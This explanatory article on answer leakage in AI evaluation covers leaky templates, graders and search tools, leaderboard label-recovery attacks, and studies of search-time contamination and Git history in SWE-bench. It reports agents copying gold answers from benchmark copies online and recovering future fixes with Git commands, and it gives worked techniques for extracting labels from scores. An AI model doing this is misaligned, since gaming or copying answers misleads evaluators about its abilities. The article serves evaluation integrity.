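# Answer Leakage Through Retrievers, Filters, Graders, Data Construction and Prompts in AI Training and Evaluation

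## How an answer can reach a model from outside it

Developers and independent evaluators compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers the evaluators already have. The stored answer to a task is its gold answer, which may be a date, a label, a software patch or a sequence of actions. A model's score is usually the share of tasks on which its output matches the gold answer or passes a check based on it. Other software sits between the tasks and the model, including programs that assemble and filter the dataset, templates that turn a task into a prompt, search tools, and graders that assign the score. Each of these is an auxiliary component, and several of them need the gold answer to work.

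Answer leakage occurs when information about the gold answer reaches a model by a route that people assume is closed when they base a claim on the model's score. Each such route is a channel. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell from the marks which student had the key. Readers of benchmark results have much the same problem, because evaluators commonly publish a model's name and score but little about how they ran the test.

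Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task and a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the system and records the scores. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using a scaffold of prompts, tools and control code. Evaluating an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so when an answer leaks through the scaffold, the model gets credit for the higher score.

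### One test item, from its creation to its score

In an invented example, an agent with a search tool must answer the question "In what year did the lighthouse at Port Ellery change to electric light?", and the gold answer is 1904.

The dataset builder, a person or a program, finds the fact on a local history page and writes the question and answer into one record. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, such a record has an "input" field for the question and a "target" field for the ideal answer or for grading guidance, and it can hold further metadata. Harbor's *Overview* describes a folder for each agent task that contains the instruction, the agent's environment, a solution script and the tests. Keeping the answer with the task is useful, and Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because a known working answer proves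 that the task is solvable and that the graders work. But it also puts the answer one field or one folder away from the question from the start. The builder can also reveal the answer by accident. In this example, the photograph that accompanies the question has the file name "ellery_electric_1904.jpg".

A filter then removes items or supporting documents that look unusable. Suppose a benchmark supplies each question with a packet of historical passages, and the answer to one question is "1904". The filter discards every passage that lacks that string, because the packet should contain the answer. All the remaining passages mention 1904, so a model can infer the answer from what they have in common, even though no single passage gives it away.

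The prompt template then turns the record into the text the model receives. A carelessly written template copies the whole record, including the answer, so the prompt ends with "target: 1904". Less obviously, a description field may contain a note that a curator wrote to remind colleagues what a correct response looks like. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) calls this route the task channel and distinguishes it from the response channel, in which the answer comes back in a message from a tool.

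A retriever is a component that fetches documents, and here it is the agent's web search. The top result for the lighthouse question is a public copy of the benchmark with its answer column intact. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar, Michael and Wang, 2025) introduced the term search-time contamination for cases where a search during the test returns material derived from the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels by how much the material reveals. For the lighthouse question, these would be a link whose address contains the benchmark's name, the local history page from which the builder wrote the question, and a page with the question and "1904" side by side.

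The scaffold controls when the agent stops. If its control loop makes the agent keep trying until it outputs the correct answer, 1904, the loop contains an oracle label, which is a gold answer used inside a method at a step where a real user would not have one. Tests of conversational agents often add a second language model that plays the customer. If this simulated user is given the full record as background, it can reveal the answer to the agent, for example by remarking that it had always thought the year was 1904.

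After the agent submits, the grader compares the submission with the gold answer. In Inspect, a scorer can do this by matching text or by asking a model, and some of the model-based scorers use the model under test as the judge by default. That is harmless as long as nothing from the grading call enters the conversation in which the model answers. The answer leaks when the grader returns "expected 1904, got 1911" and the harness permits another try. Even a bare "wrong" rules out one answer. One of the UK AI Security Institute's example tasks allows an agent three attempts, which is reasonable for a hidden password that nobody could guess, but on a question with four options, three attempts would raise a pure guesser's chance of success from 25% to 75%.

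The last component is the archive of results. An agent may be able to open logs from earlier runs, which contain the question, verdict and gold answer. Evaluators may also publish their transcripts for transparency, and a search engine can then index them. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, since files left over from earlier runs can raise scores as well as cause failures.

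### Gold answers in training

Training legitimately uses gold answers as targets or to determine rewards. In supervised training, developers show a model questions with good answers and adjust its parameters until it produces answers of that kind. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the gold answer also appears in the model's inputs, the model can succeed by copying it, and its success no longer shows that training taught it a skill.

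Most of the components in the test have a counterpart in training. Suppose the lighthouse question is a training example. If the template leaves "target: 1904" in the prompt, training rewards the model for finding that line. A builder who wants a worked explanation may show a second model the answer and ask for the reasoning, and the resulting text may assume 1904 from its first sentence. If the training environment contains the solution file, an agent that opens it earns the same reward as one that does the research, and probably earns it faster.

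Some training methods give a model the answer by design. In on-policy self-distillation, the subject of the critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), one copy of a model acts as teacher and sees the worked solution with its final answer. The student copy sees only the question and learns from the teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts. Information that only the teacher sees is called privileged information, an idea the review traces back to 2009. This breaks no rule, and the student must still work without the solution at test time. The risk is that the student learns to imitate the confidence of a teacher that has seen the answer, without having the information that justifies it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also counts it as leakage when information from the training set-up appears in the student's own transcripts.

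### Leakage, contamination and grader gaming

A model can get a high score it did not earn even when no answer leaks during the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish most cases by asking whether an event changed the information available to the system about the answer, or only what the scorer does with the answer.

If the agent finds "1904" in yesterday's log, it has obtained the answer from the log, and this is answer leakage. If the agent never finds the year and instead submits a list of all the years from 1850 to 1950, a grader that only checks whether the submission contains "1904" will accept the list. This is grader gaming, in which an agent gets a high score from a flawed grader without doing the task or obtaining the answer.

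In training-data contamination, the test item was already in the model's training data. The answer is in the model's parameters when the trial starts, so no event during the trial changes the information the system has. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) also distinguishes a hidden training history from a change of information during the run under evaluation. An evaluator who suspects the search tool can switch it off and repeat the test, but can't do the same with an answer the model has memorized. An evaluator can rule out contamination by writing new questions after the model's release, but this doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answers once they are online.

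Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, divide cheating in evaluations into grader gaming and solution contamination. Solution contamination means that an agent has access during a test to information that improperly reveals the solution. It is wider than search-time contamination because it includes answers in the agent's own working environment, such as a configuration file that contains the solution or a code repository whose history records how programmers later fixed the bug that the agent is supposed to fix. It is narrower than answer leakage, which also includes cases where a prompt template leaks an answer to a model that has no tools.

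Leakage should be distinguished from grader gaming because the two need different repairs. Isolating the test environment and reviewing transcripts help against leaks, while gaming requires a better grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task when, and only when, it has the capability being tested, and outcome validity if a positive result indicates success. A leak damages task validity and a grader that can be gamed damages outcome validity, but the match is loose because task validity also fails when a task is impossible.

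Some incidents involve both a leaked answer and a weak grader. For example, a coding agent reads the expected outputs in a test file and writes a program that prints exactly those values. CAISI lists hard-coded test values under grader gaming, which is fair because better tests would have caught the program. But the agent also learned the answers by reading the file. Angulo and colleagues would record the two events separately, which seems right because the grader would still be weak if the file were hidden, and replacing the tests wouldn't stop the agent from reading the file.

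CAISI argues that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of a measurement, whether or not the model meant to cheat.

### Why leakage depends on the claim

The same web search can be legitimate in one test and a leak in another. If the lighthouse question tests research skill, the agent should find the local history page, but if it tests reasoning from a packet of old documents, that page lets the model skip the reasoning. The benchmark's own answer column is a leak in both tests, because no real researcher would find one.

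According to Angulo and colleagues, having seen information beforehand counts as contamination only if it lets the system earn its score without using the capability that the evaluators claim to measure. CAISI judges what a model may use by the realistic setting that the evaluation tries to imitate. For example, a programmer fixing a bug can read documentation but cannot see a fix that has not been written yet.

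Researchers had the same argument earlier in classical machine learning, where a program learns to predict labels from tables or images. One taxonomy of data leakage includes a category for illegitimate features, which are inputs that stand in for the correct output, such as a record of the drug used to treat the disease a model is meant to predict. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) object to lists of forbidden practices that ignore the task. For instance, using unlabelled test cases during learning would be leakage in an ordinary test of generalisation to unseen cases, but it can be valid in transductive learning, where the aim is to label one fixed, known set of cases.

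This relativity lets an evaluator who discovers after the run that the agent looked up its answers redescribe the benchmark as a test of looking things up. The new description may be true, but it supports a much smaller claim than the original. Evaluators therefore need to settle the claim, and the list of permitted information that follows from it, before they see the scores.

### Leaks that arrive and leaks that an agent finds

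The photograph's file name, the filtered packet and the carelessly written template are passive leaks, because the model receives the answer in its input whether or not it has any tools. A copy of the benchmark on the web is an active leak, because the agent has to go and get it.

Angulo and colleagues draw a similar contrast, but they tie it to time. In their account, the data reach the model during training, while during evaluation the model obtains the data itself, first from its own environment, then from the web, and in the extreme case from beyond the barriers of the test. The prompt template does not fit this scheme well, because it takes effect during evaluation even though the model does nothing to obtain the answer. It is therefore better to separate the question of when the answer reaches the model from whether the model sought it.

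The difference also determines who is responsible for a leak. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Under the rules in its *leaderboard integrity update*, a submitter who gives the agent task-specific information is cheating, and the organisers remove the whole submission. If the model itself finds a solution on the internet, the organisers call it reward hacking and score that trial zero.

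An auditor can often find a passive leak by reading the prompts and data files, without running a model. An active leak depends on which tools the agent has and how resourceful it is, so one agent may find an answer that another misses on the same benchmark. Evidence of an active leak is usually in the transcript, as a search query or a command that opened a file. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's developers cannot certify it as free of active leaks for later users, so whoever publishes a score has to check the run behind it.

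### From exposure to a wrong score

A leak may not change a score, because the model may not use the leaked information or may have answered correctly without it. Uptake is the share of exposed items on which the model uses what leaked. Inflation is the observed score minus the score the same system would get with the channel closed.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, the answers to 40 of them are exposed, and the model uses the leak on 20 of those. Uptake is then 50%. If the model gets all 20 right but would have solved 12 of them unaided, the leak added 8 correct answers, and inflation is 8 out of 200, or 4 percentage points. Counting only the exposed items might have suggested an error of 20 points.

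The direct way to measure inflation is a closed-channel rerun, which repeats the test with one suspected channel removed and everything else unchanged. This is easy when a template prints the answer, because the tester only has to delete that line. It is much harder with a search tool, because disconnecting the agent from the web removes the local history page as well as the leaked answer column. In a test of research skill, the drop in the score would then combine the effect of losing the leak with the effect of losing legitimate help.

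## Theory: when information counts as leaked and how far it can raise a score

Evaluators need a rule for what counts as legitimate help so that they can close leaks without removing it. Researchers in data mining, the search for predictive patterns in large datasets, needed such a rule earlier, after leaks caused controversy in several of their public prediction contests. *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman, treats leakage as the introduction of information about a prediction's target that should not be legitimately available to the modeller. The target is whatever the model has to predict, which for a benchmark question is the gold answer.

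### Which information is legitimate

Kaufman and colleagues call an input legitimate for a particular target if whoever eventually uses the model could observe that input when they need to infer the target. Suppose a bank wants to predict, on the day someone applies for a loan, whether the applicant will default. The applicant's income is a legitimate input, but the number of payment reminders in their file is not, because the bank sends reminders only after payments are late. If the bank instead wants to predict which late payers it will have to take to court, the number of reminders becomes a legitimate input.

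Using the reminders to predict default would break the no-time-machine requirement, which bars a prediction from using information from its own future. The requirement is easy to check when records carry dates, but it isn't enough for most AI benchmarks. An agent that copies "1904" from a benchmark's answer column has not used information from the future, because the lighthouse changed to electric light long before anyone wrote the question. The requirement matters most for questions about events whose outcome was unknown at the time the test simulates. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) applies it to models that judge whether a claim is true. Its training objective rewards a classifier for retaining evidence about truth and penalises it for retaining information about future outcomes.

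*Leakage in data mining* proposes learn-predict separation as a practical remedy. Whoever collects the data tags each piece as legitimate or illegitimate for a given target. The modeller builds the training examples only from legitimate pieces, and the model finishes learning before it receives the evaluation cases. This works well for a fixed table of loan records. It is harder to apply to an agent, because the agent receives new text from search engines, tools and error messages while working out its answer, and nobody can tag the whole web in advance.

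### Leakage as information

A component can leak if its output makes the answer easier to predict for someone who already has the question. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely options leave 2 bits of uncertainty, two options leave 1 bit, and a known answer leaves none. If Q is the question, A the gold answer and C the component's output, the information that C adds is

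I(A; C | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, C)

where H stands for average remaining uncertainty. The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information. If a filter's surviving passages rule out two of four options, it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the same subtraction for neural networks that first estimate a set of human-readable concepts and then predict a label from those estimates. It counts as leakage whatever the estimates reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. An evaluator of a search tool likewise has to condition on everything the claim permits, such as the local history page in a test of research skill, by putting it to the right of the bar with Q, and count only the remaining information as leakage.

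The formula also assumes a perfect reasoner. The question "What is 17 × 23?" fully determines its answer, so a template that prints 391 adds zero bits, even though it would help a model that is bad at multiplication. In practice, the particular model's uncertainty matters, and an evaluator can test it by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the component's output. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) ran this test on a query tool with 100 hard problems and a small model whose step-by-step thinking was disabled. The model scored 10.20% from the problem alone and 12.16% with one of the tool's replies added, so the replies seldom contained an answer it could simply copy. The check could still miss a reply that reveals the answer only to a model that reasons about it.

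The number of bits leaked is also a poor guide to how much a score will rise. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average suited to long series of transmissions, whereas someone guessing a secret may see only one output. If each question has 16 equally likely options, a guesser scores 6.25%. A leak that always rules out eight wrong options conveys 1 bit and raises the score to 12.5%. A leak that gives the full answer to a quarter of the questions, and nothing on the others, also averages 1 bit but raises the score to about 30%.

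*Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) defines maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing correctly. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) extends the measure to cases where the guesser already has side information, such as the question.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose a benchmark has N items, the answers to E of them are exposed, and the model uses the leak on U items. If closing the channel changes nothing on the other items, they cancel out when the evaluator subtracts the closed-channel score from the observed one. On the U items, the leak adds U × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it) correct answers. Dividing by N gives the change in the score, and U/N is the exposed share, E/N, multiplied by the uptake, U/E. Therefore

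inflation = exposed share × uptake × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

with both accuracies taken over the items on which the model uses the leak. Here are two invented benchmarks of 500 questions each:

| Benchmark | Exposed share | Uptake | Accuracy with the leak | Accuracy without it | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 2.4 points |
| Hard questions | 10% | 80% | 95% | 5% | 7.2 points |

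On the easy benchmark, the model uses the leak 240 times but gains only 12 correct answers, because it would have solved 216 of those questions anyway. On the hard one, it uses the leak 40 times and gains 36. A reviewer who only counted leaks in the transcripts would therefore worry about the wrong benchmark. The count still limits the possible gain, since each use can add at most one correct answer. If the model used leaked answers on 3% of the items, they raised the score by at most 3 points.

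Estimating inflation requires the model's unaided accuracy on the affected items, which takes a rerun to measure. Using its general accuracy instead can make the estimate badly wrong, because an agent may look for answers mainly when it is stuck. Suppose an agent would solve 70% of all questions unaided, but only 20% of the ones it looks up. If it looks up 15% of the benchmark and gets all of those right, inflation is 0.15 × (1 − 0.20), or 12 points. Using the general accuracy gives 0.15 × (1 − 0.70), or 4.5 points.

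The cancellation can also fail. An agent that copies one answer may use the time it saves on another task, and the leak then raises its score on an item where it copied nothing. If the leaked answer is wrong or out of date, the bracket in the formula can be negative.

Some components can't be removed without making the test meaningless. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) studies systems that ask clarifying questions, so the test needs a responder to answer them. Its diagnostic is the score with the actual responder minus the score with an ideal one. This is very close to the definition of inflation, except that the evaluator replaces the component with a well-behaved one instead of removing it.

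### Retrying until the grader accepts

A grader can leak an answer without printing it. If a guesser tries the options of a four-option question one at a time until the grader returns "correct", the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. The first attempt fails with probability 3/4, and the second then succeeds with probability 1/3, which adds 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 to the chance of success. Each later attempt adds the same amount, so the guesser's expected score is 25% after one attempt, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four.

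Counting the possible sequences of grader replies gives the same numbers. Before the second attempt, the guesser has seen either "correct" or "wrong", and those two possibilities double the chance of naming the right option. Before the third attempt, there are three possible sequences ("correct", "wrong" then "correct", and "wrong" twice), and the chance has tripled. In general, if the answer and the guesser's strategy together determine every reply, the number of possible sequences is the largest factor by which the replies can raise the chance of a correct guess. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of that number.

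Retries also hide differences between models. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly on the first attempt, and picks at random from the remaining options whenever the grader rejects its choice, scores 60%, 73%, 87% and 100% after one, two, three and four attempts. A model that only guesses also reaches 100% by the fourth attempt.

### Recovering labels from a leaderboard score

Individual answers can leak even when a contest returns only one score for a whole test set, as many do. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered every answer from such scores in a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

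The contest used log-loss. For each test item, a contestant submits a probability for every possible label, and the log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true label. The loss on an item is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Contestants can choose the probabilities so that each combination of true labels produces a different log-loss.

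Whitehill's small example has two items with three possible labels. The contestant submits probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder for item 1, and e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder for item 2. Depending on the true label, item 1 then costs 2, 1 or about 0.70, and item 2 costs 8, 4 or about 0.02. The possible averages are:

| | Item 2 has label 1 | Item 2 has label 2 | Item 2 has label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
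| **Item 1 has label 1** | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| **Item 1 has label 2** | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| **Item 1 has label 3** | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the leaderboard shows 3.00, item 1 must have label 1 and item 2 must have label 2.

On a larger test set the contestant probes a few items at a time. For items with known labels, the contestant submits the right label with near certainty, which costs about zero. For items not yet under attack, the contestant gives all c labels the same probability, which costs ln c whatever the truth is. With n items in total, k already solved and m under attack, the cost of the m items is

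m × (their average loss) = n × (reported loss) − (n − m − k) × ln c

A program then searches the cᵐ possible labelings for the one that matches this loss. Numerical precision limits m, because the number of labelings grows exponentially with m and their losses get closer together. Whitehill found usable probabilities for six items at a time, which have 729 labelings, but not for seven.

Contestants had to build a classifier of cervical scans, and could make five submissions a day on a test set of 512 images with three possible labels. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. Specifying one of three labels for each of 512 images takes about 812 bits, so each score revealed roughly 8 bits on average. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set, and Whitehill's entry fell to 225th because it still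 gave equal probabilities for the new images.

Rounding the scores weakens the attack only gradually. Whitehill simulated a leaderboard that scored a fixed quarter of 2,048 items, and the contestant did not know which ones. The recovered labels were 93.6% accurate when the leaderboard showed five decimal places, 59.4% with three and 38.8% with one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) later showed that one score can reveal every label in a dataset if the arithmetic is precise enough, and that other versions of the attack survive noise and limited precision.

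### Random guesses and the Ladder

Log-loss is unusually revealing because its value depends on the exact probability the contestant gave each true label. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works with plain error rates. The contestant submits k random lists of yes/no labels, keeps those whose reported error is at most one half, and takes a majority vote among them for each item.

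Suppose the hidden labels are 1 0 1 1 0, and the contestant has kept the lists 1 0 1 0 1, 1 1 0 1 0 and 0 0 1 1 1. Each of them is right on three items out of five. Their majority vote is 1 0 1 1 1, which is right on four. The example is a lucky one, but the effect is real on average. With n hidden labels, a kept list beats chance on each label by an amount of order 1/√n, and voting over many lists adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list has an error of at most

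1/2 − Ω(√(k/n))

where Ω stands for "at least a constant times". For 4,000 labels, a normal approximation gives an apparent accuracy of about 57% after 400 submissions and about 64% after 1,600. On items that the leaderboard does not use, the same list still does no better than a coin toss. Rounding is little help here because the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n in each score, about 0.016 in this case, while Kaggle rounded to 0.00001.

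Their defence, the Ladder, has the leaderboard store the best error so far and a step size, η. If a new submission beats the stored error by more than η, the leaderboard rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η, stores it and returns it. Otherwise it returns the old value. If the stored error is 0.42 and the step is 0.01, the leaderboard returns 0.42 both for a submission with an error of 0.415 and for one with an error of 0.60. The contestant can no longer tell which random lists did slightly better than chance.

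The proof counts possible histories of replies, as in the retry example. An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so there are few histories for a contestant to exploit. With a suitable step, the gap between the posted best score and the true one is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 on 4,000 labels multiplies √(k/n) by ten, but raises the Ladder's bound by about 11%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomised version.

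This security means contestants get less feedback, since they learn nothing about a submission that fails to improve on the best. The loss seems tolerable. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real Kaggle leaderboard from 1,785 submissions, using a version of the method that sets its own step size, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) restricted feedback further, giving AI research agents a single bit per submission, "improved" or "not improved". The agents found models at least as good as those they found with full numerical scores. For 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the paper's formula bounds the score error at 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, with 95% confidence overall.

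The protection weakens if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens when a leaderboard reports several criteria, because a submission can be the best under one weighting of the criteria and mediocre under another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Their attack submitted random rules for routing prompts between two existing models. When the leaderboard released the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated, in 95% of trials the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard released only new records in the overall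 score.

These attacks show how much a score can leak to someone trying to extract the answers. Ordinary developers seem to extract far less. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder.

Apicella and colleagues would not call ordinary reuse of a test set leakage. In their view, picking the best of many models on one test set causes a bias from multiple comparisons, but no knowledge passes from the test data into training. Under the information measure, leakage is a matter of degree. A developer who keeps the best of eight models has received at most 3 bits about the test set, whereas Whitehill received 812.

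### Whether looking up the answer is a skill

Some people would object that using any available information is a form of competence, because a good assistant consults every source it can reach and a sensible agent checks whether someone has already solved a problem. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, acknowledges a "gray area" here, because modellers want to use all their domain knowledge even though some of it may not generalise into the future.

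Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein won a 2011 contest on predicting links in a social network with the help of de-anonymisation, which means working out who the people behind the anonymous records were. In Kaggle's Titanic contest, where entrants predict which passengers survived, some scored 100% by looking up the survivors, according to the blog post *The Many Faces of Data Leakage*. These examples are awkward because de-anonymising a network takes expertise, and even looking up the passengers takes some initiative.

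The two sides disagree about what the score is supposed to mean, though they may agree about what the entrants did and how clever it was. A perfect Titanic score is good evidence that an entrant can find a passenger list, but it is no evidence that the entrant's model can predict survival from age, sex and ticket class. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's leaderboard score summarises one released evaluation, and that claiming one system is better than another also requires defining the quantity being compared and a rule for deciding the winner.

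A useful test is whether the method would still work on a case whose answer nobody has recorded. Whitehill's method would not, as the fall to 225th place showed, and a clinic with a new scan would gain nothing from it. An agent that finds and reads primary sources, however, might do well on a new question.

The objection is right in one common situation, where users will have web search and will mostly ask questions that the web can answer. A score without search then understates how useful the system is to them. Evaluators can serve both these users and readers who care about unaided reasoning by publishing scores with and without search.

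## Experiments with web search and code history

Many closed-channel reruns block web search or the stored history of code repositories, because evaluators can do this without rebuilding the test. As in the lighthouse example, part of any drop in the score may come from losing legitimate help.

### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets, including benchmarks with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a paper from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks that had copies on Hugging Face. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions. The researchers asked each GPQA question four times.

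A short program looked for exposed questions by checking the address of every page that an agent retrieved. It flagged a question if an address contained "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA attempts. The check can produce false positives. For HLE it searches for the letters "hle", so it would also flag a Hugging Face dataset with "athlete" in its address. It also misses copies on other sites and does not check whether the page showed the answer. Some transcripts, however, leave little doubt that the agent used a leaked answer. In one, the agent worked out a wrong answer, found the gold answer in a Hugging Face copy and submitted that instead.

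The researchers first compared accuracy on the exposed questions with accuracy on the rest. On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 percentage points more accurate on the exposed questions, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. On GPQA, accuracy was slightly lower on the exposed questions. Either result can be misleading because the two groups contain different questions.

A better test was to block Hugging Face and repeat the exposed questions, which lowered accuracy on them by about 15 points. In the rerun, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on GPQA also fell, an effect that was not visible in the first comparison. The exposed GPQA questions were probably unusually hard for this agent, so the leak only brought it up to its normal accuracy.

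Only 3.4% of HLE questions were exposed, so a 15-point gain on them adds about half a point to the overall score. The researchers point out that small differences matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that order, but this estimate includes only copies on one website.

The size of the leak also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. HLE and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that dataset builders add so developers can recognise the data and keep it out of training.

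### Five search conditions

The researchers also ran each benchmark under five conditions: ordinary search, no search, search without Hugging Face, search of Hugging Face alone, and search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with ordinary search as with no search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. GPQA scores barely changed across the five conditions.

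Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain from search on HLE and SimpleQA, so most of the gain came from elsewhere on the web. Some of it was surely ordinary research, but some may have been copying from other places where the questions appear, such as papers that print examples. Blocking one site is not enough to tell how much of the gain came from each.

The date limit was meant to exclude copies of the benchmark, because a page from before a benchmark's release cannot be a copy of it. On HLE and SimpleQA, agents with the date limit scored well above agents with no search but below agents with ordinary search. The shortfall could be due to later copies or to legitimate pages that appeared after the release. Perplexity also told the researchers that its filter relies on the dates in a page's metadata and may not work on pages that lack them. The search results could therefore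 include newer pages and miss older ones.

### Medical questions and three levels of exposure

A page's address does not show whether the page gave the answer away. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* therefore uses a different detector for each of its three levels of exposure:

- For benchmark metadata leakage, a set of text patterns picks out links associated with a benchmark, or with a site that hosts datasets or exam questions.
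- For question-context leakage, a program finds the longest stretch of text that a page without the answer shares with the question, and divides it by the question's length.
- For explicit answer leakage, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides whether it gives the answer away.

People checked the detector that flags explicit answers on two benchmarks. On one, every leak it reported was real, and it found 83% of all leaks. On the other, 95% of its reports were correct.

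The researchers mostly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose transcripts they could read in full, on six benchmarks of medical questions. The agent opened a page with the answer for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, and for 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older one that exam-preparation sites have widely copied. After a MedMCQA answer appeared, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 19% to 79%. This slightly overstates the increase, because turns without a provisional answer counted as wrong. Suspicious links alone did not reliably predict success, since on two of the six benchmarks the agent did worse on questions with such links than on the others.

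The researchers estimate that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without a suspicious link (20.8%). Because the two sets differ, the gap mixes leakage with differences in difficulty. Leakage probably had a smaller effect, since the agent saw an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and three extra correct answers would add 2 points. The rest of the gap comes from questions with a suspicious link but no explicit answer, which may have been easier.

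High exposure to leaked answers can also barely raise a score. On 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points, including any gain from leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the PubMed index of medical papers, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

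### How a code repository keeps its future

SWE-bench and similar coding benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the project as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch that passes hidden tests. The programmers' fix is the gold answer.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how that fix can remain in the agent's copy of the project because of the way the version-control program Git stores history. Git saves each version of a project as a commit, which contains a snapshot of the files and a link to the previous commit. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. The benchmark's builder usually copies the entire repository, including its history after the bug, and then resets it to the commit before the fix. The reset changes which commit a branch points to but leaves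 the later commits on the disk.

An agent can reach later commits containing the fix in several ways. If a branch or tag still leads to the fix, `git log --all` lists the commit and `git show` prints the changed lines. If the builder has deleted those branches and tags, the reflog, Git's record of where they used to point, may still lead to the commit. Even when nothing points to it, Git's integrity check, `git fsck`, can list it as a dangling object. Git removes such objects only during garbage collection, and keeps recent ones by default. To remove the later history, a builder has to delete the branches and tags that lead to it, clear the reflog and have Git prune immediately.

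In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported this flaw on SWE-bench's public issue tracker, under the title "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". Agents had used Git commands to read later commits that contained the gold patch. The benchmark's maintainers believed their existing code removed future history, and they said the flaw had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 blog post from the coding-tool company Cursor, that the maintainers repaired the flaw by removing the later history from the environment images, the ready-made file systems in which agents work, and did more cleaning in early 2026.

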